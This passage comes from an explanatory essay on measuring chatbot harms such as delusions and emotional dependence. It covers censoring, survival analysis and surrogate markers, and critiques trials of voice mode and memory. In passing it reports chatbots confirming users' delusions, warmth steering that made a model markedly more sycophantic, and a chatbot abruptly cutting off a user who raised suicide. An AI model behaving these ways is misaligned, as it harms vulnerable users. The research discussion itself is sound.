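Starting to follow people only after their exposure began causes a different problem, because those most easily harmed may no longer be in the group being studied. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened with hormone replacement therapy. An observational study compared women already on the therapy with women who weren't, and the therapy seemed to protect against heart disease. A randomised trial later found that it raised the risk. Other researchers then reanalysed the observational data, comparing women who had just started the therapy with women who hadn't, and also found a higher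 risk.

The same thing could happen with memory. Suppose two random groups of 100,000 users each include 1,000 susceptible people, and only those people can have a crisis. One group has memory on and the other has it off. In each half-year, half of the remaining susceptible people have a crisis in the group with memory on, and a quarter do in the group with it off. Anyone who has a crisis then leaves the study.

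| Period | Crises with memory on | Crises with memory off | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | 500 | 250 | 2.0 |
| Months 7–12 | 250 | 188 | 1.3 |
| Months 13–18 | 125 | 141 | 0.9 |

A company that began its study in month 13 would conclude that memory slightly protects people, even though it still doubles the risk for every susceptible person who remains. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* shows the same drift in simulated trials, where susceptible people drop out of the two groups at different rates.

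Vandenbroucke and Pearce doubt that this fully explains the hormone results, and note that the same studies of existing users gave roughly correct answers for blood clots, strokes and breast cancer. They would keep existing users in a study but report the results separately by time since first exposure. A company could easily do this, because it knows the day each user's memory feature was turned on.

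The product also keeps changing during a long study. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It notes that many long experiments test a sequence of updates instead of one fixed change. If a company compares users with memory on to users with memory off for a year and replaces the model twice, both groups get the new models, so the comparison remains fair. But the result is an average over three models and may not apply to the next one.

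### When harmed users leave

A user who is deteriorating may move to another chatbot, lose interest in everything, or go into hospital. Relatives may close the account. In each case the company's records stop before anyone knows the outcome, which statisticians call censoring.

Suppose that a company randomly gives memory to half of 20,000 users and surveys everyone who is still using the product after six months. Memory truly doubles the risk of a crisis. Families tend to blame the chatbot for the crises in the memory group, so 70% of the people affected there leave before the survey, compared with 40% in the other group. One in five of everyone else leaves too. (All of these numbers are invented.)

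| | Memory on | Memory off |
|---|---|---|
| Users at the start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Crises within six months | 40 | 20 |
| People who leave after a crisis | 28 | 8 |
| Other people who leave | 1,992 | 1,996 |
| People who answer the survey | 7,980 | 7,996 |
| Crises the survey finds | 12 | 12 |
| Apparent risk | 0.15% | 0.15% |

The risk ratio in the survey is 1. The usual check, comparing dropout rates between the groups, would not reveal a problem, because the rates are 20.2% and 20.0%. If 70% of the affected people in each group had left, the ratio would still have been about 2, but the company could hardly have distinguished 12 cases against 6 from chance.

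The best remedy is to find the people who left. *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment* studied clinics in Zambia that had lost touch with 28,111 patients. Researchers tried to trace about 10% of them, learned whether 2,163 were alive, and found that 17% of the lost patients had died. Adding this information raised the estimated two-year death rate among all patients from 1.9% to 7.0%.

Tracing one in ten wouldn't be enough in the memory example, because it would find only about three crises in one group and one in the other. The company would have to contact nearly everyone who left, or sample more heavily from those whose use changed sharply before they left. The people it reached might also differ from those it didn't. *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy* reports that, compared with patients still in care, death rates were higher among lost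 patients whom researchers traced in five African countries, but lower among those they found through linked records in South Africa's Western Cape. The two populations differ, so the method of finding people may not be the only reason for the contrast.

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by keeping in touch with people independently of the product. Of the 439 Character.AI users who answered the second survey by Zhang and colleagues, 108 had stopped using the app. Character.AI's logs would not have shown how those people were doing. The remaining users were also not a random sample, since each additional standard deviation in intensity of use at the start nearly doubled the odds of still using the app a year later.

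### Following people for long enough

Survival analysis uses the information from people who leave for as long as they remain under observation. In each period, the researchers divide the number of new cases by the number of people still in the study. They then multiply the chances of getting through each period unharmed:

chance of no crisis by time t = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

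Here d is the number of crises in a period and n is the number of people at risk when it begins. Suppose 10 of 1,000 users have a crisis in the first month and another 490 leave at the end of it. Of the remaining 500, 5 have a crisis in the second month. Dividing 15 by 1,000 gives a risk of 1.5%, which is too low because it treats the 490 users who left as if they had no crises in the second month. In each month d/n is 1%, so the formula gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2%.

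This assumes that people who leave would have had the same later risk as those who stay. Researchers can relax the assumption with weights like those used to adjust for confounding, but based on each person's chance of staying in the study. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* warns that the method needs information about the people who left, which is often unavailable. A company would at least have their usage data up to the day they left. Weighting still fails if, among people with the same usage, those in crisis are more likely to leave.

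The analysis also needs a measure of exposure that suits the harm. Cumulative exposure counts all use so far, as in studies of smoking and lung cancer, and could be the number of months someone has had memory switched on. Lagged exposure leaves out recent use to guard against reverse causation. For example, researchers might compare September's crises with use up to June. *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases* explains that statistical adjustment won't remove bias from reverse causation, and suggests studying people who took up the exposure for an unrelated reason. For voice, these might be people who began using it when they got a job with a long drive. Researchers should choose the lag in advance, because trying twelve lags and reporting the most striking result is likely to produce an apparent effect by chance.

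As with heavy use, researchers shouldn't define long-term use by what people do after follow-up starts. Hansford and colleagues describe an analysis of an ovarian cancer chemotherapy in which this mistake made the treatment appear to cut the hazard by 44%. Properly aligning the starting times changed the estimate to a 12% increase, which could have been due to chance.

One solution is to copy each person's record at the start and assign one copy to each plan, such as "keep memory on for six months" and "switch it off within a month". Analysts drop a copy when the person departs from its plan, and weight the remaining copies to correct for those departures. A crisis in the second week counts under both plans if the person's record still fits both.

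Zhao and colleagues surveyed people again two weeks after their experiment in giving up AI, and those who had given it up for longer still felt less lonely. They also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives, which they hadn't clearly done when the experiment ended. But 76% of that group answered the later survey, compared with 66% of the control group, so differences in who replied could explain some of the result. The group that had given up AI for longer also said they were still using it less, so the new differences may not be a delayed effect of the original two weeks.

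For serious harms, the most useful follow-up would probably be to link usage data to health records. In their paper on chatbot safety testing, Morrin and colleagues suggest looking at hospital admissions, detention under mental health law, changes of medication and self-harm. They would keep names separate from the data and restrict the analysis to secure research systems. If people consent when they join the study, before anyone is ill, researchers can see a later admission even if the person has moved from ChatGPT to Gemini. Health records won't show an emptied savings account or a broken friendship, so researchers would also need to survey users and, with their permission, somebody close to them.

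### Using an early sign instead

A company may not want to wait a year for a result about a model it will have replaced by then. It can instead use a surrogate outcome, an early measure that stands in for a later one, as when doctors measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that 20% to 78% of medical trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. They warn that such trials are typically smaller and shorter and may therefore provide too little information about harms, which is a serious drawback for a study of harm.

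A good surrogate has to do more than predict the outcome. *Informed decision‐making* sets out the conditions that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989. The surrogate must predict the outcome, an effect on the surrogate must lead to an effect on the outcome, and the surrogate must capture all of the treatment's effect. If W is the feature, S the surrogate and Y the later harm, the last condition is

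P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

If attachment to a chatbot is a valid surrogate for the harm that memory does, similar people with the same level of attachment must have the same risk of a later crisis whether or not their chatbot has memory. If memory also harms people by repeating their false beliefs back to them, those whose chatbot has memory will have a higher risk at the same level of attachment, and attachment will not be a valid surrogate.

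*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early markers because one rarely captures a treatment's whole effect on a later outcome. The method uses two sets of data. The first follows people long enough to show how the markers relate to the outcome, but doesn't need to record who had the treatment. The second comes from a short experiment that shows how the treatment changes the markers. In the simplest version, researchers multiply the change in each marker by the strength of that marker's relationship to the outcome, then add up the results to estimate the treatment's effect on the outcome.

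For example, suppose that each extra point on a sleep-problem scale goes with 10 more crises per 10,000 people, and each extra point on an attachment scale with 5 more. A short experiment finds that memory raises the first score by 0.2 points and the second by 0.4. The predicted effect is 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 4 extra crises per 10,000 people. (These numbers are also invented.)

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, where a randomised trial had tracked people for nine years. They used data from three other places to estimate how early employment, earnings and welfare payments related to later employment, then tried to predict the nine-year result in Riverside. In the trial, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points.

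| Early data used | Early effect on employment, taken at face value | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |

This result is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. Early employment is the same outcome as later employment, measured sooner, and the first 18 months were part of the nine-year average. There is no equivalent early measure of a psychotic episode before it happens. The index also needed about 18 months of data to get close to the nine-year average, which is longer than many models stay in service.

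### When the marker moves and the outcome doesn't

The surrogate index requires that the short experiment be free of confounding, that the markers capture the whole effect, and that the markers relate to the outcome in the same way in both datasets. The last two assumptions can't be checked with those datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the final outcome.

If the markers miss part of the effect, the prediction will be wrong by roughly the missing amount, at least when the markers differ little between the groups. In the illustration, suppose memory also causes 3 crises per 10,000 among people whose sleep and attachment don't change. The index would still predict 4 extra crises per 10,000 when the true number was 7.

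The relationship between marker and outcome can also change. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks on an advertisement may predict purchases when the advertisement is informative but not when it is clickbait. Something similar could happen if a company trained its model to deflect declarations of love. Expressions of attachment would fall within a week, but a user convinced that the model was conscious might keep that belief and stop mentioning it.

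Unobserved confounding can also bias the index. Loneliness might increase both a person's attachment to a chatbot and their risk of a later breakdown, even if attachment did no damage. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such confounding makes surrogates overstate long-term effects, and can even leave short-term engagement rising while long-term retention falls. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to handle unobserved confounding, but it still requires measured long-term outcomes.

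A surrogate measure can improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that was approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which were associated with cardiac deaths. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

Such reversals seem to be uncommon on online platforms. Most of the experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted thought that short-term and long-term effects usually have the same sign. Changes to content quality are one exception. When Facebook turned off some of its quality filters for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. This exception is relevant here because an overly agreeable model might also please people at first.

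These platforms' experience is only a rough guide to rare harms. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checked 200 experiments at Netflix and found that predictions from 14 days of data led to the same statistical conclusion as the measured 63-day effect about 95% of the time. But the predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that proved clearly beneficial at 63 days. Netflix was also predicting a later value of something it could already measure for every user, and a company can't measure breakdowns that way.

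### Has anyone validated a marker?

None of the obvious candidates for chatbots seems to have passed a test against later serious harm.

Companies watch attachment most closely. In the Character.AI study, using chatbots for companionship and disclosing more to them were each indirectly associated with lower well-being, but only by about 0.02 standard deviations. The four-week trials also measured attachment, but they were too short to link it to a harm that takes months to appear. Attachment may also be too narrow a measure. Raters found romantic attachment to the AI in only 15 of the 185 Human Line accounts, while 57 described a belief that the AI was conscious. Some people may have left their attachment out of their accounts, but a monitor that looked only for declarations of love could still miss many delusions.

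Sleep is a promising surrogate because timestamps show when someone is awake at four in the morning. But they don't show when that person sleeps, so a night-shift worker would look much like someone becoming manic. Raters found lost sleep in 29 of the Human Line accounts, which is probably an undercount because the form for relatives had no question about it. Lost sleep could also be an early symptom of an illness that the chatbot didn't cause, in which case it might be a useful warning sign but a poor surrogate.

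The evidence on social contact is somewhat better because some of it comes from a randomised experiment. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI led people to spend more time with others in person, and that people who socialised more after one week tended to be less lonely at the end of the second. The researchers randomly assigned the break from AI but not the socialising, so something else could explain the link between socialising and later loneliness. The outcome was also loneliness a week later, which is much less severe than a breakdown. A company can't observe how much time its users spend with others in person, so it would have to ask them.

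Certainty in beliefs is the measure closest to how a chatbot might feed a delusion. Morrin and colleagues propose asking people after a chat how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. Nobody yet knows which changes in these answers predict illness. Certainty can also rise because the model gave someone good evidence, and certainty has little bearing on harms such as isolation.

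Validating any of these four markers would require long studies that record both the marker and the eventual outcome. Athey and colleagues recommend building up a library of surrogates that have worked across several studies. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment. According to them, a company learning an index purely from experiments needs at least as many long experiments as the index has markers, so an index of these four would need at least four.

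### Judging the whole trajectory

Morrin and colleagues also argue that safety tests should judge how a conversation develops instead of grading its last reply. A test of the last reply would give equal scores to two conversations that end with the chatbot urging the user to see a doctor, even if in one it did so as soon as the user mentioned being followed and in the other it first spent 200 messages helping to work out who the followers were.

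One proposal is for tests to report when the model first confirms a delusion, whether it later corrects itself, and whether recalling something from memory leads to agreement and then escalation. The proposal also includes using survival analysis to estimate how many turns usually pass before the first dangerous sign. This would let a company compare two versions of a model by how quickly conversations go wrong as well as by how often.

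Some tests already work partly this way. Psychosis-bench runs 12-turn scenarios and scores the model's reply in each turn for confirming delusions, enabling harm and offering help. SIM-VAIL runs conversations of up to ten turns with simulated users, who vary across five kinds of psychiatric vulnerability and six aims, such as seeking validation or avoiding a problem.

The argument is convincing as a criticism of single-reply tests, but ten or twelve turns are still one sitting, and the trajectory of a conversation is still only a marker of harm. For example, a chatbot that abruptly refuses to continue once suicide comes up would pass many tests, although research on psychotherapy and crisis lines that Morrin and colleagues cite suggests that breaking off contact may do harm. If the user then moved to another chatbot, the first chatbot's company would never learn of any harm.

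OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about signs of danger in a conversation. ChatGPT can now consult these notes during later conversations, so it might treat an ordinary-looking question differently if the user had talked about suicide the week before. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, uses them only for serious safety concerns, and separates them from the memory that personalises replies.

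In tests spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The conversations were simulations of difficult cases, so the results don't show how real users fared. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary can affect later conversations.

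Safety summaries are a sensible response to danger that emerges over several conversations. At present they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not growing dependence, financial loss or delusions that involve no threat of violence. They are kept for a limited time, which protects privacy but makes them a poor record for studying harms that take a year to develop.

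## Randomised trials of voice and memory

Comparisons of heavy and light users go wrong mainly because people choose how much to use a chatbot. A randomised trial removes that choice. If researchers assign the voice channel at random, lonely people, people going through a divorce and people with an unnoticed illness should be in both groups in roughly equal numbers. One research team has run a four-week randomised trial of voice, and another has run one of the same length for memory.

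### The voice trial

The voice trial was the other half of the OpenAI and MIT project that looked for emotional signs in ChatGPT's logs. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. Participants received a special ChatGPT account and $100 for using it at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modalities and, independently, to one of three tasks. The modalities were text only, Advanced Voice Mode with a "neutral" personality that was more distant and professional than ChatGPT's usual one, and Advanced Voice Mode with a more "engaging" personality. For the tasks, one group got a personal topic each day, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, another got a practical one, such as learning to budget, and the third could talk about anything. In total,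 981 people finished, or about 109 in each of the nine combinations. Because the researchers assigned modality and task independently, they could pool the tasks when comparing modalities, which gives about 327 people per modality.

Four questionnaires supplied the outcomes:

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Scale | First measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8 | 1 to 4 | Start of the study |
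| Socialising with other people | LSNS-6 | 0 to 5 | Start of the study |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | ADS-9 | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |
| Problematic use of the chatbot | PCUS | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |

According to Phang and colleagues' summary of the first version of the paper, from March 2025, people in both voice groups were significantly less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than people who typed, after adjustment for age, gender and time spent with the chatbot. The advantage shrank with longer use. People who spent a lot of time with the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than people who spent as long typing.

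These effects were small. Loneliness at the start predicted loneliness in week 4 with a coefficient of 0.877, so most of the differences between people at the end already existed at the start. The largest coefficient for an interaction involving the conversation tasks was about 0.05.

In the October 2025 revision of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the researchers detected no significant effects of modality or task on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more still did worse, whichever group they were in. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence that voice protects people from loneliness is therefore relying on a result that the researchers no longer put forward.

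### Everyone had a chatbot

At the end of the four weeks, participants were on average less lonely and socialised less than at the start. We can't tell whether ChatGPT caused either change, because every participant used it. Loneliness might have fallen because the season changed, or because people enjoyed taking part in a study. Some people probably joined in an unusually lonely week and then returned to normal.

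Random assignment supports only comparisons between the groups. If talking to ChatGPT in any form made everybody 0.1 points lonelier than they would otherwise have been, all three modalities would share the increase and the trial would not detect it. The trial also cannot measure the effect of memory, because memory was switched on for both the text and voice groups.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a control group without a chatbot. It randomly assigned 183 people to either text with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Overall, using Replika had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships.

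This is a better comparator, but the trial was small. In a simple comparison of two groups of about 90 people each, a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations would reach statistical significance only about half the time. Word games may also do people some good, which could make a harmless chatbot look slightly worse than it is.

Guingrich and Graziano found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a bigger impact on their social lives. This isn't evidence of harm, because the scale measured how far each answer was from neutral, whether the impact was helpful or harmful. The study also didn't randomise how humanlike the chatbot seemed to people. Those who wanted company more at the outset tended to see it as more humanlike, and they may differ from other people in many ways.

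### Why adjusting for time is a mistake

In the March 2025 analysis of voice, people who typed spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with the chatbot, while the two voice groups spent 5.56 and 6.16 minutes. The researchers adjusted for this difference, in effect comparing five minutes of talking with five minutes of typing. But the extra time was partly a result of having voice, and adjusting for something that the treatment has changed can undo much of the benefit of randomising.

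One danger is that the adjustment removes part of the effect. If voice harms people by keeping them on the app for longer, that harm belongs in the answer. In the simplest case,

total effect of voice = effect at a fixed number of minutes + (extra minutes × effect of each minute)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that voice lowers loneliness by 0.04 points when daily minutes are held fixed, and that each extra minute a day raises it by 0.03 points. The voice group that averaged 6.16 minutes a day spent 1.81 minutes more than the text group, which adds about 0.054 points. The total effect of voice is then −0.04 + 0.054, or about +0.014 points. This is a very slight increase in loneliness, although the analysis that adjusts for minutes would show a decrease.

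The adjustment can also create an effect out of nothing. Suppose that neither voice nor time spent has any effect on loneliness. Half the people in each group happen to have a bad month, perhaps because of a breakup, which makes them 0.2 points lonelier and also leads them to use the chatbot for two more minutes a day. Voice conversations take two minutes longer for everybody. The result looks like this:

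| | Minutes a day | Change in loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Text, ordinary month | 4 | 0 |
| Text, bad month | 6 | +0.2 |
| Voice, ordinary month | 6 | 0 |
| Voice, bad month | 8 | +0.2 |

Loneliness rises by an average of 0.1 in both groups, so a plain comparison correctly finds no effect. Now look only at people who used the chatbot for six minutes. The ones who typed were all having a bad month, and the ones who talked were all having an ordinary one. A regression that adjusts for minutes fits these figures perfectly:

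change in loneliness = −0.4 + 0.1 × minutes − 0.2 × voice

The analysis leads to the false conclusions that voice makes people less lonely and that every extra minute makes them lonelier. Real data would be much messier, but the March version of the paper reported the same two findings.

The safe analysis compares everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, regardless of how long they used the chatbot. It can also adjust for age and gender, which a chatbot can't change, and for scores measured before people started using it. But the "initial" scores for dependence and problematic use came from the end of the first week, after people had used their assigned version for several days. If voice had made people more dependent within three days and the effect had then held steady, an analysis adjusted for those scores would have missed most of it.

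### Minutes were not random

The link between heavy use and bad outcomes remained after the revision and received most of the public attention. Although it comes from a randomised trial, it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. The trial randomly assigned participants to type or talk, but they chose whether to stop at five minutes or carry on for twenty. For time spent, this is an observational study of 981 people, with the same weaknesses as any other comparison of heavy and light users.

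Phang and colleagues divided participants into ten groups by total time spent with the chatbot. The heaviest users socialised less by the end and reported more dependence and problematic use. However, participants who were lonelier before the study also tended to have more emotional conversations during it, which suggests that people's existing loneliness explains some of how they use the chatbot. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, but, as in the Character.AI study, that can't account for anything that happened later.

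The small amount of use also makes a strong causal reading hard to believe. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. It is much more likely that people who were having a bad time talked to the chatbot a little more than that a few minutes' difference did much to anyone's social life. Because use was so low, the trial also included nobody like the users who talk to a chatbot for three hours a night.

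To learn how time spent using AI affects people, researchers would have to randomise it, for instance by capping some people at ten minutes a day. Zhao and colleagues did something similar when they paid people to give up AI assistants, and found a small fall in loneliness.

### Who was left at the end

Fang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people, but fewer than two in five finished the study. The team also excluded some people after assigning them to groups. These losses could bias the comparison if, for example, an engaging voice kept lonely people in the study while lonely people who had to type got bored and left.

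ChatGPT's design also prevented the researchers from stopping people in the voice groups from typing, which weakened the contrast between the groups. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, and some may have gone back to typing. The trial therefore tested the effect of having voice available, which is probably smaller than the effect of using it all the time. That may be what a company needs to know when deciding whether to offer the feature, but it isn't a good guide to how voice affects somebody who uses nothing else.

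### Why the voice logs look worse

In the logs, most emotional signs were several times as common in voice conversations as in typed ones. In the trial, voice users did no worse on the questionnaires, and they did slightly better in the first version of the analysis. Both results can be true because the two studies measured different things in different people.

The log analysis counted features of conversations, such as pet names and requests for comfort, while the trial's main results came from asking people how lonely or dependent they felt. Those features are markers at best, because a person can confide in a chatbot every evening and feel better for it.

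The same classifiers run on conversations from the trial give a fairer comparison, and they did not show the large excess for voice. The classifiers that examined ChatGPT's messages even flagged text conversations more often than conversations with either voice. This is fairly strong evidence for Phang and colleagues' explanation of the logs, that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice.

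The trial's evidence isn't conclusive, because the trial also changed what people talked about. It gave two-thirds of participants a topic each day, whereas people normally start a conversation when they have something to say. The model's personality also affects the classifier counts. The engaging voice triggered more of the classifiers for ChatGPT's messages than the neutral voice did, but users did not respond with more emotional messages of their own. A company that monitored only its model's messages would have concluded that the engaging voice had changed the relationship, despite little sign that it had changed the users.

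Another possibility is that voice mode mainly harms people who would choose it for company. A trial in which most participants had never used voice mode could easily miss this. Researchers could check by asking all participants at the start which mode they would prefer, randomising them regardless, and analysing those who preferred voice separately.

### The memory trial

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested memory in a randomised trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The team, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race, to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91.2% reached the end, which is far better retention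 than in the voice trial, and the dropout rate didn't differ between groups.

The model was Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta has released openly, so researchers can alter its internal workings. The model had memory for 999 people and started afresh every day for the other 997. To provide the memory, a second model, GPT-4o, summarised each conversation, noting facts about the user, their preferences and feelings, and any advice the AI had given. The researchers added these summaries to the first model's instructions and told it to use them.

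Participants were also randomly assigned a topic and a level of "relationship-seeking" in the model. Half discussed their emotional lives and half debated British policy. The five levels of relationship-seeking ranged from cold and formal to very warm. A warm version would joke, claim to have feelings and experiences, and confide in the user more as time went on. The researchers created these versions by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to such behaviour, then adding or subtracting up to one full dose of it. Unlike a written instruction to be friendly, this is hard for a user to override by asking the model to behave differently.

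In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session with one of the same models and answered questions again about five weeks later. People were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so differences between their results are only suggestive. The second study also can't measure the effect of memory, because there were no earlier conversations to remember.

### Memory that people noticed but that changed little

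The memory treatment was clearly delivered, so a failure to deliver it does not explain the lack of an effect. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, people whose model had memory gave an average answer of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the others.

Yet memory made no significant difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the AI, or to their emotional and social health. Its clearest effects were on what people thought the AI was. The table compares these effects with those of the other two treatments, in points on a 100-point scale.

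| | Memory | Emotional topics instead of policy | Warm model instead of cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the AI as more of a friend than a tool | +2.98 | +5.72 | +14.48 |
| Feels that AI seems conscious | +4.53 | +5.42 | +11.01 |

The effect on friendship is barely distinguishable from zero, with an interval from 0.47 to 5.50. The evidence for an effect on perceived consciousness is stronger, and this effect might also matter more, because many of the Human Line accounts described a belief that the AI was conscious. But participants were asked how conscious AI assistants *seem*, and most did not think that AI is really conscious.

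Kirk and colleagues suggest that a model's warmth may create an illusion of memory. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a warm model rated it 13.2 points higher for remembering them than those with a cold one did. If a company asked users whether its assistant "knows them", their answers would partly reflect the assistant's tone.

The result is good evidence that this kind of memory has little effect on average wellbeing over a month. The estimate of warmth's effect on emotional health was precise to about 0.05 standard deviations either way, and the memory comparison involved slightly more people. But rare, severe harms would barely change the average. If memory had lowered wellbeing by two standard deviations in one person in 200, the average would have fallen by only 0.01 standard deviations.

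The average also pools very different situations. Only about 200 of the 1,996 participants had the most worrying combination, a warm AI model with memory that talked to them about their private troubles. Others had a cold model that remembered their views on public policy. The main statistical models let the effect of memory vary with the AI's warmth but not with the topic, so they can't show whether memory matters more when the conversation is personal.

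The published results also omit the outcome closest to manipulation. Every week, participants discussed a moral dilemma with the AI, and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. These tasks could show whether a model that remembers someone has more influence over them. Kirk and colleagues collected the data but are saving the analysis for another paper. Nobody tested whether the model repeated users' mistaken beliefs back to them, though laboratory tests of memory suggest it might.

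Four weeks of short conversations also give a chatbot little to remember. ChatGPT can now draw on years of chats that people had for their own reasons. Neither voice nor memory seems to have had a longer or larger randomised trial in 2026. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports a year-long study, but the participants chose their own level of use.

### More attached, but no better off

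Warmth had much larger effects than memory. People who talked to a warm model scored 10.34 points higher on feeling understood than people who talked to a cold one, and 6.04 points higher on feeling sad when the week's conversations ended. They also relied on the AI slightly more and scored 5.83 points higher on inclination to seek AI companionship in future.

The researchers found no measurable improvement in people's emotional or social health. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, and the difference in social health was 0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10. People felt a little better immediately after talking to a warm model, but the benefit faded over the month. They found the warm model 11 points more engaging than the cold one in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth.

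This result gives mixed support for using attachment as an early sign of harm. Attachment clearly responds to how a company designs its model, and isn't just a trait that lonely people bring with them. But over the four weeks, attachment rose without any average decline in wellbeing, so it would have been a false alarm.

The moderately warm model, at 0.5 of a dose, produced the strongest attachment. Very warm models seem to have put some people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale and put the typical 2025 release at 0.28 of a dose, closer to 0.5 than to either extreme. A company that tested only its coldest and warmest versions could miss the one with the largest effect.

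It's unclear how much of this is due to warmth itself, because steering the model towards warmth also made it much more sycophantic in tests before the trial. Its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at one and a half doses in the cold direction to 88.6% at one and a half doses in the warm direction, a somewhat wider range than participants experienced. People may have become attached to the model because it was friendly or because it agreed with them.

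The researchers also tried to measure attachment through behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye to their AI, which took time and earned them nothing extra. About 44% did so, but people with warm models were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones. Users of the coldest model also said goodbye quite often, and 15.8% of them felt more negative about the AI afterwards. Company telemetry records behaviour, which here distinguished the groups less well than asking people how they felt.

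### One extra person in 23

The most quotable number from the trial is that for every 23 people who talk to a warm model instead of a cold one, one extra person will show signs of dependency. This is a number needed to harm, which is one divided by the difference in risk:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with the exposure − risk without it)

If 30 people in 10,000 have a crisis with memory on and 20 do with memory off, as in the first illustration, the difference is 0.001 and the number needed to harm is 1,000. Unlike a risk ratio, the number needed to harm reflects how common the harm is. When a risk doubles, it is a million if the original risk was one in a million, and 10 if the original risk was one in ten. It applies only to a particular outcome, period and comparator.

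In this trial, Kirk and colleagues used daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was to estimate whether each person's liking for it was rising or falling. They did the same for "wanting", using the weekly question about sadness when the conversations ended. They counted people whose liking was falling while their wanting rose, 23.0% of all participants, as showing signs of dependency. Most people's liking and wanting moved in the same direction.

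The idea comes from research on addiction, in which people keep craving something they enjoy less and less. But the definition sets no minimum size for the trends. A person whose sadness ratings over the four weeks were 40, 38, 39 and 42 has a rising trend, and she meets the definition if she also found the AI slightly duller than in week 1. The researchers tested in a supplement how much the size of the trends mattered, but the headline figure is based only on their direction.

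Two features of the study probably increased the number of people in this category. Sadness rose in every group, mostly in the last week of the study, when participants were about to lose the AI. Liking was more likely to fall in the warm group because it had started higher. Someone who rates a warm model 80 at first and 75 later has a falling trend, even if she still likes it more than anyone likes the cold one. Some of what the researchers counted as dependency may therefore be novelty wearing off while participants were sad about losing the AI.

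The test was also lenient, because it was one-sided and so tested only for an increase. That is defensible, because the researchers had predicted an increase, but it halves the p-value, the probability of a result at least this large if there were no effect. The reported p of 0.025 would be about 0.05 in an ordinary two-sided test. A number needed to harm of 23 means a difference of about 4.3 percentage points, and by a rough calculation the 95% interval for that difference runs from almost zero to about 8.7 points. The number needed to harm could therefore be as low as 12, or so high that warmth makes practically no difference.

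The evidence is stronger for people who had both a warm model and emotional conversations. Compared with people who debated policy with a cold model, one extra person in 11 showed the pattern (p = 0.002). This is about what we'd expect from adding the separate effects of warmth and emotional topics, which total two extra people in 23.

Multiplying these numbers by a real product's number of users would not give a reliable estimate of harm. Few companies sell an assistant as cold as the comparator, so switching from today's typical model to a slightly warmer one would probably change the outcome much less. The outcome also isn't a clinical diagnosis, and no one knows how many people who show this pattern ever come to harm.

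### The people these trials can't speak for

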